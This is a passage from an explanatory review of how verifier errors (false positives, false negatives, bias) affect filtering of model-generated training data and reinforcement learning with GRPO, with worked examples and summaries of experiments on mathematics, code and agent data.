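| Tolerance above the model's error (e < δ) | (d/n) × the smaller of 1 and (δ/σ)⁴ | Helps if the noise is well above the tolerance |
| δ < e < σ | (d/n) × (δ/σ)⁴ | Helps most |
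| δ < σ < e | (d/n) × (δ/σ)⁴ | Helps, but fewer and less varied examples survive |
| σ < δ < e | d/n | Little or no improvement |

Halving the tolerance relative to the noise can thus cut the inherited error by a factor of up to 16. But too much noise adds its own error and makes the verifier reject more of the output. In Sheen and Zhou's simulations, an intermediate noise level worked best.

Stricter checking can increase sampling error when training updates only some of the weights, as developers often do to save compute. The frozen weights keep their original errors, which also disturb the estimates of the other weights. A stricter filter keeps fewer examples, so this disturbance averages out less. When the noise is larger than the model's error, the two main sources of sampling error balance at a tolerance of about √(f/n), where f is the number of frozen weights and n is the number of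 real examples. With 10 frozen weights and 2,000 real examples, that is about 0.07. Sampling error rises below this tolerance.

Sheen and Zhou also analyse repeated rounds in which every weight changes. The original error shrinks by a constant factor each round if the tolerance is small relative to the noise, but it cannot fall quickly if the tolerance is large.

Their analysis is more realistic than the biased-verifier paper's in one respect, because they use random inputs while that paper fixes the inputs along separate directions. But they assume a verifier that knows the truth exactly and never accepts an answer outside its tolerance. A numerical answer rule with a correct reference comes close to this, but a model grader that accepts a third of wrong answers does not.

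### More samples do not raise precision

A developer who lacks correct solutions to a hard task can keep sampling until the verifier accepts an output. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that resampling cannot remove false positives, because an accepted output has the same chance of being correct whether it came from the first attempt or the thousandth.

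Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single task. If the verifier accepts a share A of all outputs, and the developer picks one accepted output at random, then after N attempts

chance of having a correct output = precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

The table applies this to one of the hard tasks from the earlier precision example, where the base rate is 2%. The verifier has 90% recall and a 5% FPR, so it accepts 6.7% of outputs, with a precision of 27%.

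| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | The chosen output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 26.9% |

At first, success rises almost as fast as it would with a verifier that never accepted wrong outputs, so the limit may not show up at all in a small trial.

In a dataset with many tasks, more sampling can lower precision. Suppose half the tasks are these hard ones and half are easy ones that the generator gets right 20% of the time. With one attempt per task, 69% of the accepted outputs are correct, because most of them come from easy tasks. If the developer samples until every task has one accepted output, half of the accepted outputs come from hard tasks and precision falls to 54%, even though the verifier's error rates are the same.

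Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with expanded tests. The share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests grew with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were solved early. Weaker models' accepted programs were also more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o. In the earlier audit of HumanEval, precision was equal for a strong and a weak model, probably because the audit used one program per task and few of the weak model's programs for hard tasks passed.

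Stroebl and colleagues suspect that the same limit applies to training sets built from weak models' output, but they did not train models to test this. They also assumed that tests never reject correct solutions, but model-written tests often do.

### Using a stricter threshold

If a verifier gives a score, the developer can raise precision by accepting only very high scores. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show how far this can go. A verifier's *ROC curve* plots its recall against its FPR at every possible threshold. As the threshold rises, both rates fall towards zero, and precision on a given question approaches

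slope × base rate / (slope × base rate + 1 − base rate)

where "slope" is the steepness of the curve at an FPR of zero. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, precision can reach 100%.

On the task with a 2% base rate, 80% precision requires a recall 196 times as high as the FPR. A threshold with 10% recall and a 0.05% FPR would meet this requirement, but the generator would have to produce about 400 outputs for each accepted one, compared with 15 at the original threshold. If the ROC curve is too shallow near zero FPR, raising the threshold rejects more outputs without reaching 80% precision. Choosing the top-scoring output from a large batch has the same limit.

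Dorner and colleagues also prove that performance at loose thresholds does not determine this limit. Two verifiers can give identical results up to a certain amount of sampling, after which one approaches perfect accuracy and the other falls to zero. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, several verifiers were almost equally good at choosing among up to three answers but diverged with more. A developer who plans to use a strict threshold therefore has to measure errors at that threshold, not average them over all thresholds.

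Asking a model grader several times and taking the majority verdict is another way to be stricter, but it can also lower precision. Iyengar shows that precision falls when voting raises the FPR by a larger factor than it raises recall. For example, if recall goes from 80% to 90% and the FPR from 20% to 25%, the ratio of recall to FPR falls from 4 to 3.6. Real graders met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight graders, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

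### Which verifier each result would justify

| Result | What to measure | Verifier it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown point | Generator error, recall and FPR for each kind of task | A lenient model grader or short test suite where the generator is usually right |
| Biased verifier | The verifier's bias and the current model's error | A moderately biased grader for a weak model and a few rounds |
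| Verifier with a tolerance | Tolerance, spread of outputs and the model's typical error | A numerical answer rule, with enough randomness in sampling |
| Resampling limit | Precision on each kind of task, at the threshold in use | On hard tasks, an answer rule, a thorough test suite or a proof checker with a sound formal statement |

The breakdown point is the least demanding of these standards, since it allows almost half the training data to be wrong. With a generator that is wrong 60% of the time, the MATH-500 grader would meet it, with a precision of 62%. A developer who wants 95% precision with the same generator needs a verifier whose recall is 28.5 times its FPR. Of the graders and test suites in the earlier table, only AceMath-7B-RM and the answer rule meet that standard.

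Recall and FPR are the easiest quantities to estimate, because a developer can label a sample of the generator's outputs. Measuring an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 wrong outputs. Confirming that an FPR is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 wrong outputs, all of which the verifier must reject. Correct outputs are scarce on hard tasks. If only 2% are correct, finding 100 of them to estimate recall means labelling about 5,000 outputs. Iyengar found that pooling a grader's error rates over all tasks biases the predictions, because graders' accuracy varies with difficulty. Each difficulty level therefore needs its own labels.

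A verifier's bias is harder to measure. In regression it is the distance between two sets of weights, but a model grader has no such weights to compare with the truth. To look for signs of bias, a developer can have experts judge accepted and rejected outputs, then check whether the grader's mistakes favour a particular style, format or conclusion. The developer has to repeat the check after each round of training, because the new model produces different outputs and may be more capable than the grader.

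## Experiments that filter generated data and retrain

Researchers have tested the theory of filters by filtering generated data, training models on what was left, and comparing the results. The clearest experiments use the same number of training examples for every model, because otherwise a filter can look harmful just by leaving too little data.

### Filtering answers to a mathematics task

Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a task with an exact check. They trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as correct if its relative error was below 1%.

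The transformer's ordinary answers were right for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was right for only 19.2%.

The researchers then generated up to 10 million examples and trained new transformers on them from scratch. Without a filter, the new model was worse than the generator even with 10 million examples. An oracle filter, which kept only correct answers, nearly doubled accuracy. The researchers also tried filters that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator once the filter let through no more than about 54% of wrong answers. Such a filter has a breakdown point of about 0.65, meaning that most of the answers it accepts are wrong if the generator's error rate is above 0.65.

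Feng and colleagues say this supports their theory because 0.65 is close to the generator's error rate. But a generator that is right 20.2% of the time has an error rate of about 80%, and the formula requires a filter that passes at most 25% of its wrong answers. With 54% of wrong answers passing, only about a third of the accepted examples were correct. The real task tolerated more errors than the theorem allows, perhaps because wrong eigenvalues are often near misses and don't all err in the same direction.

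A further set of runs used a million examples each and a looser tolerance of 2%. Training from scratch on unfiltered answers gave 60.5% accuracy, and training on answers that passed the oracle filter gave 72.1%. Training on the best of 50 candidates for each matrix gave 84.0%, although about 10% of those answers were wrong. Choosing the best candidate probably worked better than filtering because it keeps the difficult matrices in the data, while the filter drops every matrix the generator gets wrong.

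Fine-tuning on the same best-of-50 data lowered the accuracy of an already good transformer from 93% to 87.3%. The theory of biased verifiers suggests a similar outcome.

### Why a stronger model chose worse summaries

Feng and colleagues' second experiment used news summaries, which can't be checked exactly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then used it to summarise all 307,000. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one.

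Three selectors each chose the best 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the generated summaries. One was an oracle that picked those with the highest ROUGE-1 scores. The other two, Llama-2 itself and a fine-tuned Llama-3 that wrote better summaries than Llama-2, each picked those with the lowest *perplexity*, meaning those to which the model assigned the highest probability per token.

A new Llama-2 trained on the oracle's top 12.5% did better than one trained on all the human-written summaries. Training on Llama-2's own selection also produced a model better than the generator. Training on Llama-3's selection worked about as well as training on a random selection.

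Low perplexity under Llama-3 means that a summary resembles what Llama-3 would write. It is a poor guide to which of Llama-2's summaries are closest to the human ones, because the two models write differently and make different mistakes. Selecting by Llama-2's own perplexity tends to favour examples that are easy to learn. That selection also included articles the generator had not trained on, so the new model could learn from those articles even though no better summarizer had checked the summaries.

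The selectors' breakdown points predicted this ranking better than their writing skill did, but the researchers needed the human-written summaries to calculate the breakdown points. A developer without such summaries would have to collect some before choosing a selector this way.

### Filtering programs with model-written tests

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) varied the filter in a more typical pipeline. A strong model, usually DeepSeek-V3, wrote programming problems, solutions and unit tests. For each filter, the researchers kept 70,000 solutions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them, plus a fixed set of 70,000 public code examples and some other text. They trained each version with three random seeds and averaged the results.

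The experiment compared three ways of writing tests. For *Minimal* tests, the test writer saw only the problem and had to produce at least three tests. For *Structured* tests, it also saw a solution and the existing tests, and aimed for about eight tests that covered unusual cases. For *Contrastive* tests, it saw several solutions and had to write tests that some of them would fail.

The table gives the main results as changes in the percentage of benchmark tasks that the trained model solved on its first attempt.

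| Change to the training data | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Structured tests instead of Minimal | +3 |
| Contrastive tests instead of Structured | +1 |
| Two tests instead of one | +3 |
| Three or four tests instead of two | Negative |
| A relaxed pass threshold or a model judge | +2 to +4 |
| More hard problems and fewer easy ones | +6 |
| Correct solutions instead of incorrect ones, same problems | +3 |

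Structured suites were both larger and more demanding than Minimal ones. Size alone probably doesn't explain their advantage, because adding tests of the same kind stopped helping after two. The model trained on data filtered with Contrastive tests scored 7 points above the base model, but some of that gain came from the public code that every version trained on.

Gureja and colleagues also had three models write the tests instead of one. This raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, lowered them by 1 in Python, and barely changed them in JavaScript. Using several models to write tests may catch more kinds of mistake, but the benefit varied by language.

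### How strict filters remove hard problems

To find out why extra tests hurt, the researchers had a model rate the difficulty of the problems that remained after filtering. The more tests a solution had to pass, the fewer hard problems were left. Hard problems are more likely to have wrong solutions, which a filter should remove. But a model writing tests for a hard problem is also more likely to get an expected output wrong, and the filter then rejects correct solutions too.

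In a made-up example, half the problems are easy, with 90% of solutions correct, and half are hard, with 50% correct. Each test has a 2% chance of having a wrong expected value on easy problems and a 20% chance on hard ones. A test with a wrong expected value rejects every solution, while a test with a correct one catches a wrong solution half the time. All tests err independently.

| Tests to pass | Accepted solutions that are correct | Accepted solutions that are for hard problems |
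|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 39% |
| 2 | 92% | 31% |
| 4 | 98% | 21% |

A developer who looked only at precision would choose four tests. The resulting dataset has almost no mistakes, but about four-fifths of its problems are easy.

Gureja and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly with two training sets. One had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, the other had the reverse, and the rest of each was medium. Solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests. The harder set gave the 6-point gain in the table, the largest of any change they tried.

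A similar comparison in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gave weaker support. Training on the programming questions that a model rated hardest gave an average score of 43.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 39.7% for programming questions chosen at random. The gain came from the mathematics and science benchmarks, while scores on the programming benchmarks did not improve. Choosing hard mathematics or science questions made almost no difference. Difficulty therefore seems to matter more in some datasets than in others.

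Accepting solutions that fail a few tests keeps more hard problems. Gureja and colleagues found that pass thresholds of 60% to 80% worked best in most of the four programming languages. On LBPP, a set of harder programming problems, lowering the threshold to 70% gained about a point with Structured tests but lost half a point with Minimal ones. A weak test suite already accepts many wrong programs, and a looser threshold admits more. One point on LBPP is only about six of its 633 tasks, so both results could be chance.

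### What correctness is worth

To check whether relaxed thresholds mean that correctness doesn't matter, Gureja and colleagues collected a passing and a failing solution for each of 41,000 problems. The "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the "incorrect" ones passed 5%. Training on the correct solutions produced a model that was 3 points better than training on the incorrect solutions to the same problems. That gain is modest for such a large difference in quality, but it shows that correctness does matter.

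The model-written tests measured correctness poorly, however. Junior programming experts wrote their own tests for 300 Python solutions, 200 that had passed Minimal tests and 100 that had failed. Of the solutions that had failed, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. Some of these could still be wrong, because people also miss faults. But two senior experts later reviewed and extended the junior experts' tests, and the original and extended tests agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. The kappa between model-written and expert tests was only 0.07, barely above chance.

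If both figures refer to the same expert tests, about 57% of the solutions that passed the model-written tests also passed the experts' tests, only slightly more than the 49% of rejected solutions that did. The experts judged only 21% of the model-written suites to be both correct and complete. Most of the others were correct but left out important cases.

Two model judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the code without running it and did about as well as Structured tests at selecting training data. Each judge's selection overlapped with the tests' selection by only about a third, so very different sets of solutions can train a model about equally well. In another comparison, model-written solutions came within a point of human-written ones for the same problems.

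### When filtering brings no gain

Guha and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments to find a good recipe for training reasoning models. To test answer filters, they had a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, write 63,200 answers. For each filter, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the answers that the filter accepted. They also fine-tuned on a random half of the answers and on the full set. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, in per cent, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

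| Selection | Mathematics data | Programming data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Answers a GPT model verified | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Answers that agreed with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |

Filtering with a GPT model as the verifier worked slightly better than keeping a random half of the data for programming, and worse for the other two types of data. No filter clearly beat training on all the data, so the team left answer filtering out of its final recipe. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong teacher, so its answers had fewer mistakes for a filter to remove.

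A separate experiment filtered programs with tests written by GPT-4o-mini. A model trained on 16,000 filtered examples scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, while a model trained on a random sample of the same size scored 38.5%. The model trained on the random sample also scored higher on two other programming benchmarks.

The two studies used different filters, which may explain why this result appears to contradict that of Gureja and colleagues. Guha and colleagues had the model write one unit test for each Python program and did not filter examples in other languages. Gureja and colleagues also got poor results with a single test, and saw gains when they used two tests or more demanding ones. Together, the studies suggest that a weak test suite can be worse than no filter.

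The size of the model being trained may matter too. On an earlier dataset from the same project, verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1% to 64.5%. Removing proof questions also lowered the smaller model's score, from 41.9% to 39.4%, so those questions were useful for training even though the numerical check could not reliably check their answers.

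### Learning from wrong answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained only on wrong solutions with models trained only on correct ones. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and a rule that checked the answers marked 22,222 solutions as correct and 25,778 as wrong. Models trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones.

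The comparison somewhat favours the wrong solutions, because there were 16% more of them and a larger share presumably came from hard problems. Even so, the result is hard to explain if a wrong final answer makes a whole example harmful. Yu and colleagues argue that the models mainly learned how to reason in steps, which a solution can demonstrate even if it contains an arithmetic error.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. Two models judged most of the reasoning in samples of 10,000 wrong solutions to be correct. Training on additional correct solutions instead of the wrong ones gave similar scores on general reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong answers often trained models better than correct human-written ones, partly because the model-written style was closer to the student model's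 own.

Wrong solutions are most useful when correct ones are scarce. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, adding five times as many wrong solutions to a set of only 512 correct ones raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) found that filtering reasoning data removed hard problems, as the test filters had done with programming data. Of 1,000 solutions, 421 had correct answers. Keeping only those removed most of the long solutions to difficult problems and reduced the standard deviation of solution length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

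### Filtering records of agents

Results for agents are mixed. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that a model trained on all records of generated command-line tasks scored 12.4% on a command-line benchmark, while one trained only on successful records scored 5.06%. The filter discarded more than half the data, so the smaller dataset could explain some or all of the drop. *Terminal-World* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a separate run on a reduced dataset. Removing failed records did more harm than reducing the dataset, probably because the failures covered harder tasks and showed how an agent recovers from mistakes.

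In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) tried to do without tests. A teacher model changed some code, wrote a description of the change, and then tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. The researchers scored each attempt by the share of the original changed lines it reproduced. They estimate that this method costs 57 times less than an earlier one that relied on test suites. Records with full, partial and no overlap trained coding agents about equally well. But a good second solution may share no lines with the first, so the records with no overlap could include many correct programs. The result therefore shows that line overlap is a poor guide to training value, but it is weaker evidence about the value of tests.

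Filtering helped in *Dockerless* (2026), which used 16,000 records of agents that had worked without a proper environment for running each project. Training on all of them did not improve the base model, which resolved 58.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks after training on the full set. Training on the best 4,000, as picked by a learned verifier, raised this to 60.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random 4,000. The gains over the random sample were larger on two other benchmarks. Because the filtered and random sets were the same size, this is better evidence than most of the agent studies offer. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) also found that keeping only the records that beat a baseline worked better than keeping everything.

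A filter's criterion can matter as much as its strictness. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared selecting agents' records by their behaviour with selecting them by their results. Selection by behaviour gave a higher overall score, 30.66 against 26.13, and the trained agent had at least one successful run in all 12 settings, compared with 10 under selection by results. Selection by results improved more individual settings, eight against seven.

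### Where the theory falls short

The theory correctly predicts that unfiltered data can make a model worse than its generator, and that filters that accept fewer wrong answers tend to do better if they don't also reject more correct ones. It fails on data made up entirely of wrong answers. With two possible answers and unlimited data, the theorem predicts that a model trained on such data will always be wrong, but Yu and colleagues' models trained on wrong solutions did almost as well as those trained on correct ones. The theorem treats each example as a single label, while a long solution contains many steps, most of which may be right.

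The theory also treats wrongly rejected examples as easy to replace. Gureja and colleagues replaced them so that every filter supplied 70,000 examples, but the replacements were less difficult. Using fewer distinct problems is not necessarily harmful. Yu and colleagues got similar results from 500 problems with 128 attempts each and from 16,000 problems with four each. A random set of 500 problems starts with roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full set, but a strict filter changes that mix.

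A developer can restore the balance between easy and hard problems by setting a quota for each level of difficulty. In the made-up example with four tests, an equal mix after filtering would require starting with nearly four times as many hard problems as easy ones, and 97% of the accepted solutions would still be correct. Sampling more solutions to the same hard problems would be less effective, because 59% of the hard problems in that example have at least one faulty test, which no correct solution can pass. The developer would need new problems or better tests.

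## Theory: reinforcement learning with a verifier that errs

A filter uses the verifier's verdict to decide whether an answer enters the training set. Reinforcement learning uses the verdict to compare the answer with others to the same prompt, so the verifier has to meet a different standard. In theory, if its errors are random, it only has to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### How random errors change the reward

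Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects it. A wrong answer then earns an average reward equal to the false positive rate (FPR). A correct answer earns an average equal to the recall, which is FPR + J, because Youden's J is recall minus FPR. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = FPR + J × true reward

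Every answer receives the constant FPR, whether or not it is correct. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which removes this constant. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the mean reward is on average FPR + J × (1 − p), and subtracting it leaves

expected reward − mean = J × (true reward − (1 − p))

A correct answer is therefore J × p above the mean and a wrong one J × (1 − p) below it, a gap of J.

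For example, on a prompt that the model gets wrong 80% of the time, a verifier with 90% recall and a 30% FPR gives correct answers an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, for an overall mean of 0.42. Correct answers therefore average 0.48 above the mean and wrong ones 0.12 below it. A verifier with 60% recall and no false positives has a mean reward of 0.12, but its correct answers also average 0.48 above the mean and its wrong ones 0.12 below it. The two verifiers give the same average signal after the mean is subtracted because both have a J of 0.6.

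GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If the verifier accepts a share q of all answers, σ is √(q(1 − q)), and the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ. The gap is now 1.2 for the first verifier, whose σ is 0.49, and 1.8 for the second, whose σ is 0.32. The sign of J determines whether the training signal favors correct answers, but the mix of errors affects how strong that signal is.

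### The share of wrong answers over time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict how training proceeds. They treat each prompt separately and each complete answer as a single choice, as if the model were picking one of several slot machines. With small updates and averages in place of random samples, the share of wrong answers p changes at the rate

change in p per step = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

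where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice for different reasons. The comparison needs both correct and wrong answers, so it gives little information when either kind is rare. The model also turns internal scores into probabilities, and a given change in a score moves a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

All the other factors are positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is above zero, the share falls towards zero. If J is zero, there is no consistent change, although the model can still change by chance. If J is below zero, the share rises until almost all answers are wrong.

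The same equation shows why random errors change the speed of learning but not its end point. For any positive J, p falls toward 0 from any starting value below 1, given enough training. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. The estimate is exact when the model is wrong half the time and both kinds of error are equally common.

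Late in training, the delay can be much longer. If the verifier has any positive false negative rate (FNR), the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share falls in proportion to 1/t². Cutting the remaining errors by a factor of 100 then takes 100 times as many steps with false negatives and 10 times as many without them.

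These predictions are about the prompts in the training set. They don't guarantee that the model will answer new prompts correctly.

The full version of the theory divides correct answers into several solution methods and wrong answers into several kinds of mistake. When J is positive, the method that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct methods, while the remaining wrong answers spread more evenly over the kinds of mistake. The model becomes more accurate but less varied, even if the verifier never errs.

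### Prompts the model never solves

If every answer to a prompt is wrong, p is 1 and the equation gives no change. A verifier that never accepts wrong answers rejects the whole group, so every advantage is zero. A verifier with false positives accepts some of the answers. Training then makes those answers more likely, which uses compute without bringing the model closer to a correct one.

Prompts that the model almost never solves are nearly as bad. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer only 0.8% of the time. Even with a perfect verifier, the equation predicts that accuracy improves about 127 times more slowly on a prompt with 99% wrong answers than on one with 50%.

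The theory is probably too pessimistic here because it treats prompts separately. A real model uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns on an easier prompt may help it find a first correct answer to a harder one.

### Two verifiers on the same mathematics problems

In the MATH-500 audits, one answer rule had an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 10.4% (J = 0.90), and one model grader had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2% (J = 0.50). Both J values are well above zero, so a model trained with either verifier should eventually learn to solve every prompt that it sometimes gets right.

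The table applies the equation to these rates. It gives the speed of learning as a percentage of the speed with a perfect verifier.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Answer rule | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 37% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 90% | 94% | 31% |
| 99% | 95% | 11% |

When the model is wrong half the time, it learns about 1.8 times as fast with the rule as with the grader, which is also the ratio of their J values. When 99% of its answers to a prompt are wrong, it learns nine times as fast with the rule. The grader accepts 34% of the answers to such a prompt, and only one in 40 of those is correct. The false acceptances increase σ, which shrinks a correct answer's advantage.

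The rule is slowest relative to a perfect verifier on easy prompts, where its wrong rejections matter most. The equation therefore implies that false positives do more damage on hard prompts and false negatives do more on easy ones. These figures assume that each verifier's error rates are the same at every difficulty level, but the audits suggest they often differ.

Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate J early, because more training won't help if J is zero or negative. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, a developer could estimate the grader's J to within about 0.12, which is enough to show that it is far above zero. But estimating a low FPR precisely enough to choose a strict filter can take thousands of labels.

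### Why a filter can fail where reinforcement learning works

According to the breakdown point from the theory of filters, a verifier with 90% recall and a 30% FPR fails as a filter once the generator is wrong more than 75% of the time. Its J is 0.6 however often the generator is wrong, so reinforcement learning with it should still work.

To see how both can be true, suppose the model writes 1,000 answers and 80% of them are wrong.

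| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 180 | 240 |
| Rejected | 20 | 560 |
| Average advantage | +0.97 | −0.24 |

The filter keeps only the accepted answers, of which 57% are wrong. Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected ones. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.18 and each rejected answer −0.85. The verifier rejects 560 wrong answers and accepts 240, so their total advantage is negative and training makes wrong answers less likely overall.

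Another difference is that reinforcement learning keeps collecting new answers. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, that these algorithms update the model on recently generated samples. The filter theorem, by contrast, describes a single round of training, after which the new model always gives whichever answer was more common in the data.

A language model samples its answers, so it might instead reproduce the mixture of answers it was trained on. In the example, 43% of its answers would then be correct, up from 20%. Filtering the new model's answers with the same verifier and training again would raise this to 69%, and a third round to 87%. Under these assumptions, repeated filtering also works whenever J is positive. The filter's stricter limit thus depends on discarding the rejected answers, training only once, and learning only the majority answer.

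The condition for reinforcement learning is sometimes stricter than the filter's. A verifier with 50% recall and a 60% FPR has a J of −0.1. If the generator is wrong only 30% of the time, 66% of the accepted answers are correct, and the filter theorem predicts a perfect model. Reinforcement learning with the same verifier would make the model worse, because wrong answers would receive a higher average reward than correct ones. A good generator can make up for a bad verifier in filtering, but not when a policy trains on the verifier's comparisons.

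### A test on programming tasks

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used GRPO with eight answers per prompt, 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems. Unit tests served as the oracle, and the researchers randomly flipped the tests' verdicts to set the error rates. They trained for 1,410 steps and averaged five runs for each setting. The table gives the share of validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

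| J | FPR | FNR | Solved | Change from the original model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted well whether the model would improve or get worse. Training with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, while training with one slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

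The test provides less evidence about the end point. After 1,410 steps, the models with noisier rewards were still behind. Their scores were rising, which is consistent with slower progress towards the same result, but Rad and colleagues did not train long enough to show whether they would catch up. Either way, a developer with a fixed compute budget would end up with a worse model.

The equation also predicted the speed of the collapse poorly. At the original model's average error rate, it predicts that the decline at a J of −0.1 is about eight times slower than the improvement at a J of 0.3 with only false negatives, and about three times slower than with only false positives. But in the same number of steps, the model trained at −0.1 lost 12.6 points, while the other two gained 3.2 and 1.8. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a failing model writes longer programs that exceed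 the length limit, and their software gives these a reward of zero. This would reject more correct programs and push J further below zero.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The difference is only about eight validation problems, which is modest evidence, but it matches what the equation implies about hard prompts. The original model got about 87% of the problems wrong, and at that error rate J/σ is 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives, so learning should start more than twice as fast with false negatives.

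Rad and colleagues explain the difference by how quickly the last errors disappear. But that part of their theory predicts the faster 1/t² decline when the verifier has no false negatives, and that setting did worse. The late-stage rates also probably didn't matter in this test, because every model still got most problems wrong.

The unit tests used as the oracle may have accepted wrong programs, so the real error rates could differ from the intended ones. Random flips are also the easiest kind of error for the theory to handle. Other teams have tested more models and other kinds of deliberately added error.

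### How a KL penalty changes the end point

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which discourages drift from the starting model, to help keep training stable. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiment to isolate the effect of the reward. In their theory, the penalty pulls the share of wrong answers back towards its original value, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward.

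The push depends on J/σ, so a noisier verifier now leads to a worse end point. If the starting model gets a prompt wrong half the time, and training with a perfect verifier reduces this to 7%, then with the same penalty the equation gives error rates of 11% for the MATH-500 answer rule and 17% for the model grader. A weaker penalty would close this gap, but longer training would not.

If J is zero, the model stays where it started. If J is negative, the verifier is misleading and the model ends up worse than before, although the penalty prevents a complete collapse.

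Another common safeguard, *clipping*, limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. Rad and colleagues show that clipping does not affect the main prediction when updates are small. A finite group adds random variation around the predicted path, inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates may be able to undo the average effect of its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

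Their *backward correction* estimates the true reward from the verdict. Rearranging the formula for the expected reward gives

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

For the MATH-500 grader, an acceptance earns a corrected reward of +1.32 and a rejection earns −0.67, so correct answers average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0. The developer has to know both error rates to apply this correction, which gets noisier as J shrinks. At a J of 0.1, the corrected rewards for acceptance and rejection are 10 points apart, so a single wrong verdict can have a large effect.

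The *forward correction* weights each answer so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. It does not try to recover the true reward, and it requires only the FNR. One set of weights that works is FNR for each accepted answer and FNR − 1 for each rejected one. With the grader's FNR of 16.2%, these are +0.162 and −0.838. Correct answers are accepted 83.8% of the time and rejected 16.2% of the time, so their average weight is zero. Wrong answers have an average weight of −J. As long as J is positive, the FPR affects how strongly the update pushes wrong answers down but not the update's direction.

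Gupta and Joshi point out that a developer has to apply either correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards. Normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel any earlier shift or rescaling.

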